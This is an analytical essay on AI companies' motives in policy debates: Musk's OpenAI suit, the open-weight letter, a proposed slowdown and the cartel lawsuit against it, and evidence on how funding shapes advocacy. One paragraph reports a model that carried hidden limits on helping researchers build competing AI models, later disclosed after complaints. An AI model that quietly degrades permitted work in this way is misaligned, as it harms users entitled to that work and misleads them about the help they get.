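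Musk has since seemed to favor some rules about catastrophic risk and resist most others. xAI signed the safety chapter of the EU's code but called other parts harmful to innovation, and at the end of 2025 it sued California over a law requiring developers to describe their training data. His position could be his honest opinion, but blocking disclosure rules would also help xAI avoid telling copyright owners what it trained on.

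### Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's restructuring

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years. In 2024 he sued, arguing that its founders had broken their promise to run it as a charity. He asked the court to undo OpenAI's for-profit structure and order $150 billion in damages, which would go to a charitable trust, according to Fortune (2026).

Musk would therefore not have kept the damages, but he would still have gained from winning. IBTimes UK's *Jury Throws Out Musk's OpenAI Lawsuit in Under Two Hours* noted that a forced restructuring could have derailed OpenAI's plans to sell shares to the public.

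The case went to a three-week trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026. On May 18, after about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had waited too long to sue. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. Musk's lead lawyer indicated that he would appeal.

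The verdict doesn't settle whether OpenAI betrayed its charitable purpose. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* explained that the jurors had to decide about the deadline first, so they never considered whether the founders had misused Musk's donations. The verdict also doesn't show that Musk sued to help xAI, though people on both sides of the case have said a lot about his motives.

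The argument for keeping OpenAI under nonprofit control had more success when people other than Musk pursued it. State attorneys general are responsible for protecting charitable assets, and they could act independently of Musk and weren't bound by the deadline he faced. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control of the business. In October both officials let a revised restructuring go ahead, on conditions that included keeping a safety committee under the nonprofit. Twelve former OpenAI employees had also filed a brief in Musk's case opposing the loss of nonprofit control.

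These people didn't all agree with Musk, and the attorneys general rejected his view that the restructuring had to be stopped altogether. But they took the central concern seriously, and none of them had a competing AI company.

### Meta's letter to the attorney general

In December 2024 Meta, which unlike Musk had not donated to OpenAI, asked California's attorney general, Bonta, to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit company. Meta argued that OpenAI had used the advantages of a charity to build a business and shouldn't be allowed to keep the proceeds. It warned that if OpenAI succeeded, other startups would begin as charities so that their early backers could get tax deductions as well as profits. It also said that Musk was well placed to represent the public.

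Meta was developing its own models and wanted to catch up with OpenAI, so it stood to gain from the delay. It had no record of concern about charity law that would suggest another motive. The letter, which Meta openly signed, is about as clear an example as there is of one company trying to slow down another through a regulator.

Part of the argument was still sound, because charitable assets must stay with the charity under a long-standing rule, and the attorneys general acted on it. The point about taxes was weaker. OpenAI's nonprofit received only about $130 million in donations, while the for-profit arm raised billions from investors who got no charitable deduction. Few founders would give up control to a charity's board for a tax advantage of that size. Musk was also poorly suited to represent the people of California because he owned a competing company.

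### Would safety rules sideline open-weight models?

In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration considered restricting Chinese models, and some American officials accused the models' developers of "distillation", training a model on a better model's answers.

On July 24 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 others published a letter defending open-weight models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not among them (Constantin, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, 2026). OpenAI and Google then signed, which left Anthropic as the most prominent holdout, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The letter had 235 signatories by early August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development*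 (2026).

Some observers accused Anthropic of wanting a ban on Chinese open-weight models to protect its business, the marketing news site PPC Land reported. Amodei replied that the company had never advocated one. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) quotes him calling open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He also argued that stopping American companies from using Chinese models would do little against hostile governments, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

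That last argument, against a ban, counts in his favor because a ban would have removed a cheap competitor from Anthropic's most important market. But he made it only after the accusation had spread, when supporting a ban would have looked terrible.

Anthropic did want tighter control of chips, a stop to large-scale distillation and safety tests for "all sufficiently capable models, open and closed". The tests would formally apply equally to both, but an open-weight developer would probably find them harder to pass, because it can't block dangerous users or withdraw a model after publishing it. A fair test would have to take those limits into account, and the most capable open models might fail it.

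The open-weight developers have a point about the extra burden on open models, but whether it is unfair depends on how dangerous those models are. Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defense would take years. If he is right, the burden reflects a real difference between open and closed models. If tests showed that open models add little to what people can already find out, the burden would mostly protect companies that sell closed ones. Amodei says that testing should settle this, which is reasonable as long as Anthropic doesn't design the tests.

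Anthropic had recently given people a reason to be suspicious when its model Claude Fable 5 came with hidden limits on helping anyone develop a competing AI model. WIRED's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* reports that the company agreed to make the limits visible after researchers complained. Hidden limits are hard to defend as a safety measure because they could ruin honest research without the researchers knowing.

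The Next Web also compared the open letter from July with Anthropic's response in June, when the US government used export controls against the company's own models. Anthropic objected then that similar capabilities were widely available from others, and the letter made much the same argument. Anthropic found the argument more persuasive when its own sales were at risk, though it could fairly answer that testing everyone's models is different from singling out one developer.

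The letter's signatories had a commercial interest in open models. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run one, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers to run them, and startups like open models because they are cheap. The letter's argument that closed models can also fail in ways outsiders can't detect is true regardless of these interests.

In *An open letter to Dario*, software developer Jake Gold (2026) proposed testing Amodei's sincerity by asking him to support a law requiring companies to publish the parameters of every model they offer to the public. Gold argued that the law would slow the race and require a real sacrifice from Anthropic. It would certainly require a sacrifice, but someone who believes that published models could help to start a pandemic would reject the law even with no money at stake, so we could not infer Amodei's motives from his refusal to back it.

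### Is a coordinated slowdown a cartel?

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to help build tools that could slow AI development if that became necessary. Fortune (2026) reported that the signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. On September 12, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, called on governments to require the same of other companies, and proposed that developers in democratic countries coordinate limits on their progress. He acknowledged that some of this coordination would be "legally challenging".

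Altman agreed within hours. Two days later he said that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption from antitrust law, which bans agreements that unreasonably restrict competition. The next day, Lehane said that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

On September 18 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company, SpaceXAI. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, found that the complaint relied on public statements and press reports rather than leaked documents or secret witnesses. The plaintiffs say the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They don't allege that the safety concerns are fake, but they want governments to make the safety rules rather than the companies, according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Collusion?*. No court has yet ruled on their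 claims.

A slowdown could be profitable for AI companies. Suppose that four companies each spend $10 billion a year on training better models, mainly to avoid falling behind one another. A company that halved its spending while the others did not would lose customers. If all four halved it together, each would save $5 billion a year without falling behind, and their subscribers would pay the same price for models that improved more slowly.

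The safety argument for coordination has the same structure. A company that slows down alone loses business, and the others build the dangerous system anyway. We can't tell from the companies' behavior which account is right, because under both they would rather slow down together. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

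How the companies spend their money would be more informative. A company that used the time gained from a slowdown as Amodei proposes would move researchers and computers to safety work, while a cartel would keep the savings. The cartel would also prefer to avoid outside evaluators, who could report that a member was breaking the agreement's safety promises, though it might find them useful for checking that no member was secretly speeding up.

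Several of the critics have a stake in the matter. *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, by Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, called the plan "a cartel by any other name". Cohere sells AI to banks and governments in competition with the companies he criticized. His best argument was a comparison with credit rating agencies. In 1975 American regulators gave official status to three agencies and never published criteria for how others could qualify. Twenty-five years later there were still only three, and they went on to give top ratings to bad mortgage investments before the 2008 financial crisis.

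The comparison with rating agencies is a good warning against giving one or two evaluators a permanent monopoly. It is weaker on conflict of interest, because the agencies took money from the companies whose bonds they rated, whereas METR says it takes none from AI companies. Gomez's own interest is also less clear than it looks, because a slowdown that applied only to the biggest developers might help Cohere catch up.

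According to Information Age's *AI giants 'want cartel-like policy', former OpenAI exec says* (2026), former OpenAI executive Zack Kass said that the companies wanted "cartel-like policy". Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, wrote that the word "frontier" sounds like statesmanship and "functions like a moat". The moat comparison is doubtful, since a moat keeps newcomers out, and limits on only the most advanced models would let them get closer to the leading companies.

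Karpf (2026) argues more carefully in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* He thinks Amodei is sincere, but that his proposals all benefit Anthropic because they would make other companies adopt practices it already has. He also doubts that evaluators with desks at Anthropic would stay independent. If they earned a fifth as much as the employees beside them, he argues, they would eventually apply for jobs there. Bank supervisors, whom Amodei cited as a precedent, are effective because the government requires banks to accept them.

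Karpf's point about salaries is strong. A ban on donations to evaluators wouldn't fix the problem, but a rule barring people from joining a company within two years of evaluating it might. Karpf is less fair in calling the plan self-regulation, since Amodei asked governments to make the evaluators compulsory and in November included them in an outline for legislation.

It isn't clear that the companies need an exemption from antitrust law. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, though many would have welcomed government guidance. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety to justify standards that reduced competition. Another thought the Supreme Court had already ruled out weighing safety against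 competition. In 1978 the Court rejected an engineers' association's claim that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings.

*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) argued that policymakers already had the tools to permit cooperation on safety. A pause is a harder case than sharing test results, and Felstead (2026) warned in June that antitrust law might prevent one.

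Anthropic has been asking for clearer rules on safety cooperation since 2023, when it was a small company with little market power to protect, so "ruse" seems too strong. But an agreement on how fast to improve products is a much bigger request than guidance on working together on safety. The simplest answer to the cartel charge would be for a legislature to set the pace, since a company that obeys a law isn't colluding with anyone. The companies could still lobby for a pace that suited them.

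### What Anthropic has given up

Amodei says that Anthropic has often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Some of this can be checked. Anthropic had a working chatbot in the summer of 2022 but held it back until March 2023, when ChatGPT was already a household name. In 2025 it stopped selling to companies under Chinese control, which Amodei said cost it several hundred million dollars in revenue. The second decision also benefited Anthropic by making it harder for Chinese competitors to learn from Claude.

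The largest cost came from a dispute with the Pentagon over a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept restrictions and canceled the contract, which OpenAI took over, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic is suing the US government for blacklisting it*. Officials then labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which Amodei said they had never done to an American company.

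Anthropic sued in March 2026 and told the court that the government's actions could cost it billions of dollars that year. In August a federal court in California found that one version of the government's supply chain risk label was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September an appeals court upheld another version two to one, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

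Some people think the dispute was good for Anthropic's business. Claude rose to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps shortly after the contract fell through, and many people who disliked OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon said they were switching. A Claude subscription costs about $20 a month, or $240 a year, so Anthropic would need roughly 830,000 extra subscribers for a year to make up for a $200 million contract, which is plausible after that much publicity. It would need more than eight million to make up for $2 billion in other lost sales.

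Amodei also describes a commercial benefit from a good reputation in general. He writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that other companies became more interested in the practice when they heard this. Attracting recruits this way is valuable because a top researcher in the industry can cost millions of dollars a year.

Still, Anthropic's motive has to be judged by what it expected when it made the decision. It could foresee losing the contract, and officials had threatened it with much worse before the final break, but it could hardly have counted on a surge in downloads. A company that cared only about profit would probably have accepted the Pentagon's terms, as a competitor did. Anthropic's refusal is good evidence that its leaders will accept losses to uphold some of their principles. It is weaker evidence about their views on regulation, because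 refusing to help with surveillance is different from asking for a law that binds one's competitors.

### Could share prices settle it?

If investors thought an AI law would help a large developer, the developer's share price should rise when the law unexpectedly passed and fall when a governor unexpectedly vetoed it. Economists often test regulations this way, comparing a company's return on the day of the news with the return they would expect given how the rest of the market moved. No published study appears to have done this for SB 1047, SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

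In the closest research, from 2023, Jeremy Bertomeu and colleagues studied Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT. They found that Italian companies more exposed to generative AI had returns about 9 percent lower than less exposed ones during the ban. This suggests investors thought losing the tool would hurt the businesses that used it. We can't tell from this whether OpenAI's competitors gained.

Nobody has used share prices to test the effect of the state laws, for good reason. OpenAI and Anthropic weren't publicly traded when California considered the laws, and Google is so big that the effect on its share price would be too small to detect. If SB 1047 had cost Google $50 million in total, that would have been about 0.0025 percent of its parent company's $2 trillion value, and the shares often move by more than 1 percent in a day.

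Anthropic's shares have traded publicly since November 2026, so researchers could study how their price responds to the next AI law. A rise might mean that investors expected the law to hurt Anthropic's rivals, that they had feared a stricter law, or that they thought a catastrophe had become less likely. The first explanation would be much more likely if smaller developers lost value on the same day, but most of them are still private and have no daily share price.

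## Does a funder change what an advocate says?

Grant records can show that a donor paid an advocate, but they rarely show whether the money changed what the advocate said. An advocate who agrees with a donor may have held that opinion before the first grant or adopted it afterward. Someone who only compares a list of grants with a list of opinions can't tell which happened.

### Selection and influence

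Funders tend to choose advocates who already agree with them (the selection effect). The funding may then change what an advocate says or leaves unsaid (the influence effect).

Suppose a company would profit from a law on AI testing, and it funds 20 out of 100 policy groups. A year later, 18 of those 20 support the law, compared with 32 of the other 80. The funded groups could have reached that count whether or not any of them changed position. The company may have picked 18 groups that already supported the law and two that didn't, and all 20 kept their views. Or it may have picked ten supporters and ten opponents, and eight of the opponents switched sides after receiving the money.

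Knowing what each group said before it got the grant would help, but it might not settle whether the grant changed the group's position. Groups change their minds for many reasons, and a company could be good at guessing which ones are about to.

A donor's choice of which advocates to fund can matter politically even if no one's opinion changes, because those it funds can outlast those it turns down. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that the AI industry can back people whose beliefs already suit it instead of paying anyone to change their mind.

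### Corporate grants and comments on federal rules

Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021), in *Hall of Mirrors*, looked for influence by checking when the money arrived. American agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule, invite public comments and consider them before finalizing it. The economists matched comments that organizations submitted from 2003 to 2016 with grants that large companies' charitable foundations reported on their tax forms. The data covered 892 companies and about 11,000 nonprofits.

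Nonprofits were much more likely to comment on a rule if a company that had recently given them money also commented on it. Shared interests could explain this, since a drug company may prefer to fund health charities, and both would naturally comment on health rules. The economists therefore compared the same pairs of companies and nonprofits across different years. On average, a pair had a 0.175 percent chance of commenting on the same rule in a given year. A grant in that year or the year before was associated with an increase of 0.133 percentage points, or 76 percent. In the strictest version, which adjusted for years when either party was unusually active, the increase was 46 percent.

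Without the same-pair comparison, the gap was 1.167 percentage points, almost nine times as large. Most of the raw link between grants and comments therefore came from lasting features of the pairs, such as a shared interest in health care. Inferring influence from overlap between donors' and grantees' opinions could exaggerate it just as badly. But the same-pair comparison can miss some influence when a company funds a nonprofit every year, because there is no year without a grant to compare.

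The order of events also mattered. In the strictest version of the analysis, grants made the year after a comment were not linked to commenting on the same rules. This makes it less likely that the companies were rewarding nonprofits for past help, or that both groups had become interested in the same subjects around the same time.

The evidence that grants changed the content of the comments is weaker. Bertrand and colleagues used software to measure how similarly two comments were worded. When a company had recently given a nonprofit a grant, their comments were more similar by 4.7 percent of a standard deviation, or 6.1 percent in comparisons of the same pair over time. The same fraction of a standard deviation in men's heights is less than a fifth of an inch. The 6.1 percent estimate is also imprecise enough that the true effect could be zero.

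They also scored how negative each comment was, in case the nonprofits were using a company's vocabulary to argue against it. Recent grants had no detectable effect on how closely a nonprofit's tone matched its donor's. So the nonprofits don't seem to have systematically opposed their donors, but this test doesn't show that they moved closer to them either.

Agencies seemed to pay more attention to a company when a nonprofit it had recently funded also commented. Their published discussion of the final rule was about 16 percent of a standard deviation closer to the company's comment. Among agencies that regularly name commenters, they cited the company about 33 percent more often. The economists did not measure whether the binding text of the rule changed.

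Bertrand and colleagues offered two explanations for this. Nonprofits might sell their comments, or a company might find a nonprofit that already agrees with it about a rule and help pay for it to comment. The timing of the grants fits both explanations. In the 2018 draft of *Hall of Mirrors*, they wrote that companies used grants to "induce" favorable comments, but in the published version they were more cautious and called the evidence circumstantial.

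In one of their own examples, Bank of America gave $150,000 in 2010 to the Greenlining Institute, which tries to help low-income families and minorities get housing and credit. The next year, both objected to parts of a mortgage rule, warning that large down payments would stop people from buying homes. Given its purpose, Greenlining might well have said that without the bank's money.

Other cases look more like influence. The Florida branch of the NAACP, the civil rights organization, received $225,000 from the utility Florida Power and Light. In 2014 it filed comments that supported the utility's position and copied its lobbying materials word for word. The branch's director later said it was clear that the branch had to support the utilities if it wanted the money. Save the Children stopped campaigning for soda taxes in 2010, after receiving more than $5 million from Coca-Cola and PepsiCo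 the year before. The charity denied any connection, so the reason for its change of position is less clear.

Journalists and campaigners found these cases by looking for scandals, so the cases don't show how common the practice is. A companion study, *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020), estimated that 6.3 percent of corporate charitable giving may be politically motivated. That is 2.5 times what companies' political action committees give in a year, but the estimate also suggests that most corporate charity isn't politically motivated.

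Even if no nonprofit changed its opinion, the grants could mislead a regulator. An official who hears the same objection from a bank and a housing charity may think they reached it independently, without knowing that the bank helped fund the charity.

### Company money in drug trials

Researchers have measured the effect of funding more thoroughly in medicine, where trials have numerical results and sponsors are usually disclosed. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), published by Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence, combined 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

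Company-sponsored studies found that the product worked 27 percent more often than other studies did, and reached favorable overall conclusions 34 percent more often. If 50 of 100 independent trials found that a drug worked, about 64 of 100 company-sponsored trials would. The reviewers rated the evidence for the 27 percent figure as moderate in quality and the evidence for the 34 percent figure as low.

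On most standard measures of quality the company studies were no worse, and they were better at keeping patients and researchers from knowing who had received which treatment. Sloppy methods therefore don't explain the difference. However, the company studies' conclusions matched their results less often, so a company could run a sound trial and still describe it too favorably.

Selection is a problem here too, because companies may mostly pay for trials of drugs they expect to succeed. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom 2024) dealt with this by comparing trials in which different sponsors had tested the same psychiatric drugs against each other. A drug looked substantially more effective against the same competitors when its own manufacturer paid for the trial, a difference that the choice of drug can't explain.

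A large part of Oostrom's explanation was publication bias, which arises when researchers or sponsors publish favorable results and withhold others. Something similar could happen at a policy group without anyone lying. If it studies ten questions and publishes only the four answers its donor will like, each report may be accurate, but someone who reads all four will get the wrong impression.

The degree of company involvement may also matter. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favored the sponsor's product in 92 percent of trials funded only by industry, compared with 80 percent of those with mixed funding. But companies might choose to fund their most promising trials alone, so this comparison has the selection problem that Oostrom avoided.

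Company money doesn't always inflate results. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found that animal studies of statins, a class of heart drugs, showed larger benefits when industry hadn't funded them. One plausible reason is that a company needs to know whether a drug works before it pays for expensive human trials. The industry-funded studies were still somewhat more likely to reach a favorable conclusion.

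The 27 percent figure can't simply be applied to AI policy. A drug company often designs the trial of its own product, whereas a foundation that supports an AI safety group may never see a report before it comes out. Policy opinions also have no equivalent of a second trial of the same drug. The medical evidence is a good reason to take funders' influence seriously in other fields, but it gives little indication of how large that influence would be.

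### What researchers have measured in AI policy

Studies of influence on AI policy have mostly looked at companies. In early 2024 Wei and colleagues asked the 17 experts they interviewed which channels of industry influence mattered most. These were the six they mentioned most often:

| Channel | What it involves | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and remedies officials discuss | 15 |
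| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings and social events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping research through money, jobs and computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding information or releasing it selectively | 9 |
| Status | Benefiting from officials' respect for technical experts and executives | 7 |
| Media capture | Sponsoring coverage or events, and ties with journalists | 7 |

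The counts show what experts had noticed or worried about, which may differ from what changes policy. Private threats to officials would be harder to notice than a conference with a company's logo on it. The interviewer also showed the experts a list of channels, which probably prompted some of their answers.

The experts' main worry was weak or absent regulation, and only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors. Two doubted it was happening. One said developers' products were not yet commercially successful enough for them to bother. That was reasonable in early 2024, but it is out of date now that investors value Anthropic at more than $1 trillion. The other said regulatory barriers were irrelevant when training a model could cost a billion dollars, which is still a fair argument about the most advanced models.

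One researcher asked a group of people at an AI ethics conference, all very critical of corporate influence, how many had ever been affiliated with Google's DeepMind, and a large share had. This shows how common industry ties are, but it is poor evidence that they had silenced anyone, since these people were criticizing the industry at the time.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked for signs of capture in 100 news articles. Researchers had shared 25 of the articles in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of three international AI summits and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act. Two people labeled each article using a list of 27 "mechanisms" of capture, such as lobbying, hiring former officials and disregarding existing laws. They found 249 instances.

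The labels required a lot of judgment. Before discussing their answers, the two readers chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They then talked through their differences and dropped any label they couldn't agree on. That removes some mistakes, but a different pair might have chosen different labels.

The choice of articles also made a large difference. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles from the forum and 3 percent of those from Reuters. Companies presumably lobbied the same amount regardless of who collected the articles, so these percentages mainly reflect what people chose to share and what Reuters chose to cover.

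Some of the mechanisms are also very broad. One, "playing victim", means complaining in public about unfair rules, so a company with a good complaint could easily get that label. Wei and colleagues count something as capture only if the public ends up worse off, whereas Birhane and colleagues counted tactics that might lead to that outcome. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how much capture occurs, yet they urge policymakers to treat it as an emergency. They may be right, but a count of 249 tactics in the news isn't enough to show that.

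*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), like the study by Bertrand and colleagues, examined comments sent to the government. It analyzed the evidence cited in 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Businesses cited less evidence than other commenters in comments of the same length. Universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited significantly more research and legal sources. This counts against the theory that companies use public comments to overwhelm regulators with technical material, though they could still do so in private meetings.

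Tran and colleagues sorted the commenters by type of organization, not by funder. A nonprofit funded entirely by an AI company, the kind of commenter *Hall of Mirrors* warns about, would therefore count as civil society.

None of these studies measures the effect of AI safety philanthropy. Wei and colleagues studied only corporate influence, and noted that other interests can shape policy in different ways. No study appears to have examined whether grants from donors such as Moskovitz and Tallinn have changed what AI safety groups say. Some groups that took such grants later denounced Anthropic, so the money doesn't always buy loyalty. But a few prominent cases can't show what happens on average.

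Researchers could try to fill the gap by matching the comments that Tran and colleagues collected with grant records and comparing the dates. But *Hall of Mirrors* relied on more than 5,000 rules, while there are only 40 AI proposals and a fairly small number of safety groups, many of which get money from the same donor year after year.

A better test would compare applicants that barely won a grant with applicants that barely missed one. The two sets should have had similar opinions beforehand, so a later difference between them would probably be due to the money. The test would require a foundation to show outsiders its scores and rejections, which could embarrass both the foundation and the applicants. Until one does, claims that donors bought the movement's opinions, or had no effect on them, are guesses.

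### How audiences react to a sponsor's name

Researchers can separate the effect of a sponsor's name from the effect of the argument by showing people the same text with different names attached. In 2012 Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues sent American doctors summaries of invented drug trials. They varied how rigorous each trial was and whether the summary named a drug company, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) or no one as the funder.

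A highly rigorous trial roughly tripled the odds that the doctors would be willing to prescribe the drug, compared with a trial of medium rigor. Naming a drug company as the funder cut the odds by about a third, compared with naming no one. Suppose half the doctors would be willing to prescribe a drug after a medium-rigor trial with no named funder. If a company were named, about 40 percent would. For a highly rigorous trial, the figure would be 75 percent with no named funder and about 68 percent with a company named.

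A good study persuaded doctors less when they learned that a company had paid for it, but it still persuaded them more than a mediocre study with no sponsor. The doctors marked down company trials at every level of quality. They also wrongly rated the methods of company trials as less rigorous, even though the summaries described the same methods. Trusting the results less is easier to defend, because Cochrane found a bias that the usual checks on methods don't reveal.

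Voters are less likely than doctors to read about methods, and political ads rarely describe any. Travis Ridout, Michael Franz and Erika Franklin Fowler found in a 2015 experiment that attack ads from unfamiliar groups were more effective than ads from candidates. That advantage disappeared when participants learned who the groups' donors were. If this holds for AI, hiding its donors makes an organization's spending more persuasive, whichever side it is on.

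Naming a sponsor can also backfire. In 2005 Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to guess the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Advisers who earned more when the guess was accurate suggested about $16 on average. Those who earned more when the guess was high suggested about $20, or about $24 if they knew their listeners had been told about this incentive. The listeners became more skeptical, but not enough to make up for the extra exaggeration, so their guesses were worse than those of listeners who hadn't been told.

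## How far should a speaker's interest lower our trust in a claim?

The listeners in the coin-jar experiment knew that their advisers had a reason to exaggerate, but they didn't know how much to discount the advice. The right discount depends partly on whether a speaker offers evidence that listeners can check or asks them to take the claim on trust.

### Arguments, testimony and the genetic fallacy

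The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a claim by its origin instead of the evidence for it. The chemist August Kekulé said he got the idea for benzene's ring structure from a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Daydreams are an unreliable source of chemical theories, but X-ray measurements later confirmed the ring.

C. S. Lewis gave a more everyday example in his 1940s essay "Bulverism". A man does his accounts and concludes that he has plenty of money in the bank. Someone who suspects wishful thinking has to check the sums, because studying the man's psychology can't confirm the suspicion. If the sums are wrong, his wishes may help explain the error.

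It is often reasonable to consider a speaker's motives when judging testimony. In Boswell's *Life of Samuel Johnson*, Johnson says that people may disregard testimony they know was bought, but can't help respecting a good argument. He compares testimony to an arrow from a longbow, whose force depends on the archer's strength, and argument to an arrow from a crossbow, which has "equal force though shot by a child". Courts make a similar distinction. A lawyer may ask a witness about payments because the jury has to decide whether to believe the witness, but the fact that a client is paying for the lawyer's own legal argument doesn't rebut it.

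In the invented case of the medical chatbots, Pell's donation to the pharmacist didn't matter, because anyone could test Northgate's chatbot. But when Anthropic said its Mythos model was too good at finding security holes to be released, most people couldn't test the model, so they had good reason to consider what Anthropic might gain by saying this. Forecasts also rest mostly on the speaker's word. When Dario Amodei puts the chance of AI going very badly at 25 percent, outsiders have no calculation to repeat.

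Many claims can be checked only in part. Northgate could publish accurate results but leave out the children's doses, so a speaker's interest is a good reason to ask what is missing. But once someone has run the full set of tests, there is no reason to trust the results any less because Northgate would profit from them.

### How much is a warning worth?

We can use Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating probabilities, to work out how much testimony should change a belief. For a warning, this depends on how much more likely the speaker would be to give it if the danger were real than if it were not.

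Suppose you think there is a 30 percent chance that some risk from AI is serious, and then someone warns you about it. The table shows what your estimate should be afterward for each of four kinds of speaker, using invented figures.

| Speaker | Chance of warning if the risk is serious | Chance of warning if it isn't | Chance that the risk is serious, given the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has no stake | 80% | 20% | 63% |
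| Profits from alarm | 90% | 60% | 39% |
| Would warn regardless | 100% | 100% | 30% |
| Loses by warning | 50% | 5% | 81% |

To see where these results come from, suppose that 300 of 1,000 such risks are serious. A speaker with no stake warns about 240 of the serious risks and 140 of the others, so 63 percent of the 380 warnings are right. A speaker who profits from alarm warns about 270 of the serious risks and 420 of the others, so 39 percent of the 690 warnings are right.

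A speaker's interest makes a warning weaker evidence of danger, but it doesn't make the warning evidence of safety. If a company would warn about AI regardless of the facts, its warning is no reason to change your mind either way. Even if Anthropic profits from fear of AI, it doesn't follow that AI is safe. A warning would count against the danger only if the speaker were more likely to warn about false dangers than real ones. This might be true of a company that invented a remote danger to distract people from a present one, but an accuser would have to show it.

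The chance that the risk is serious would fall to about 10 percent if either the speaker who profits from alarm or the speaker with no stake said nothing.

The last row explains why people so often quote the warnings of AI companies' own leaders. American courts usually exclude secondhand statements, but under a related rule they may admit one from an unavailable witness if it was so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have said it only if it were true.

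People disagree about which row the companies belong in. According to Claims Journal's *Lawsuit* (2026), President Trump questioned why AI leaders would call for regulation that, "if strongly implemented, will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Trump took this as grounds for suspicion, but if he is right about the regulation's effects, the leaders are speaking against their interest and their warnings deserve more trust. If a slowdown would save the companies money, as the theory of an AI cartel implies, they belong in the second row.

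### When talk costs nothing

Speakers adjust what they say to how listeners will react, and listeners know this, but the table treats each speaker's habits as fixed. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard economic model of this problem. In the model, an adviser knows something that a decision-maker doesn't, and can say anything about it without penalty. The decision-maker can't check what the adviser says, but knows which way the adviser leans and by how much.

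*Module 4*, a set of lecture slides from Duke University (Jiang, 2025), works through the simplest version with a manager and shareholders. The same numbers can describe AI policy. Suppose the danger from AI lies anywhere from 0 to 100, with every level equally likely. The government wants its rules exactly as strict as the danger requires, while the adviser wants them 10 points stricter. Each side's dissatisfaction is proportional to the square of the distance between the rules and its ideal.

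The adviser can't credibly report an exact figure. If the government believed exact figures, an adviser who thought the danger was 50 would report 60. The government would learn to subtract 10, the adviser would start adding 20, and the reports would soon be uninformative.

But the adviser can credibly say "low" for a danger below 30 and "high" for anything above it. The government then sets the rules at the middle of the reported range, which is 15 for "low" and 65 for "high". An adviser who sees a danger of 20 wants rules at 30, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so the adviser truthfully says "low". The cutoff is 30 because an adviser who sees a danger of exactly 30 wants rules at 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65.

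This adviser's reassurance is more informative than the alarm. "Low" narrows the danger to a range of 30 points, but "high" leaves a range of 70. In general, each category has to be wider than the one below it by four times the adviser's bias:

aᵢ₊₁ − aᵢ = (aᵢ − aᵢ₋₁) + 4b

Here the a's are the boundaries between categories and b is the bias. A bias of 1 point allows up to seven categories, and a bias of 5 points allows up to three. A bias of 25 points (1/4 on a scale from 0 to 1) doesn't allow even two, because wherever the government drew the line between them, an adviser who saw a danger just below it would prefer to say "high". The government therefore ignores the adviser and sets the rules at 50.

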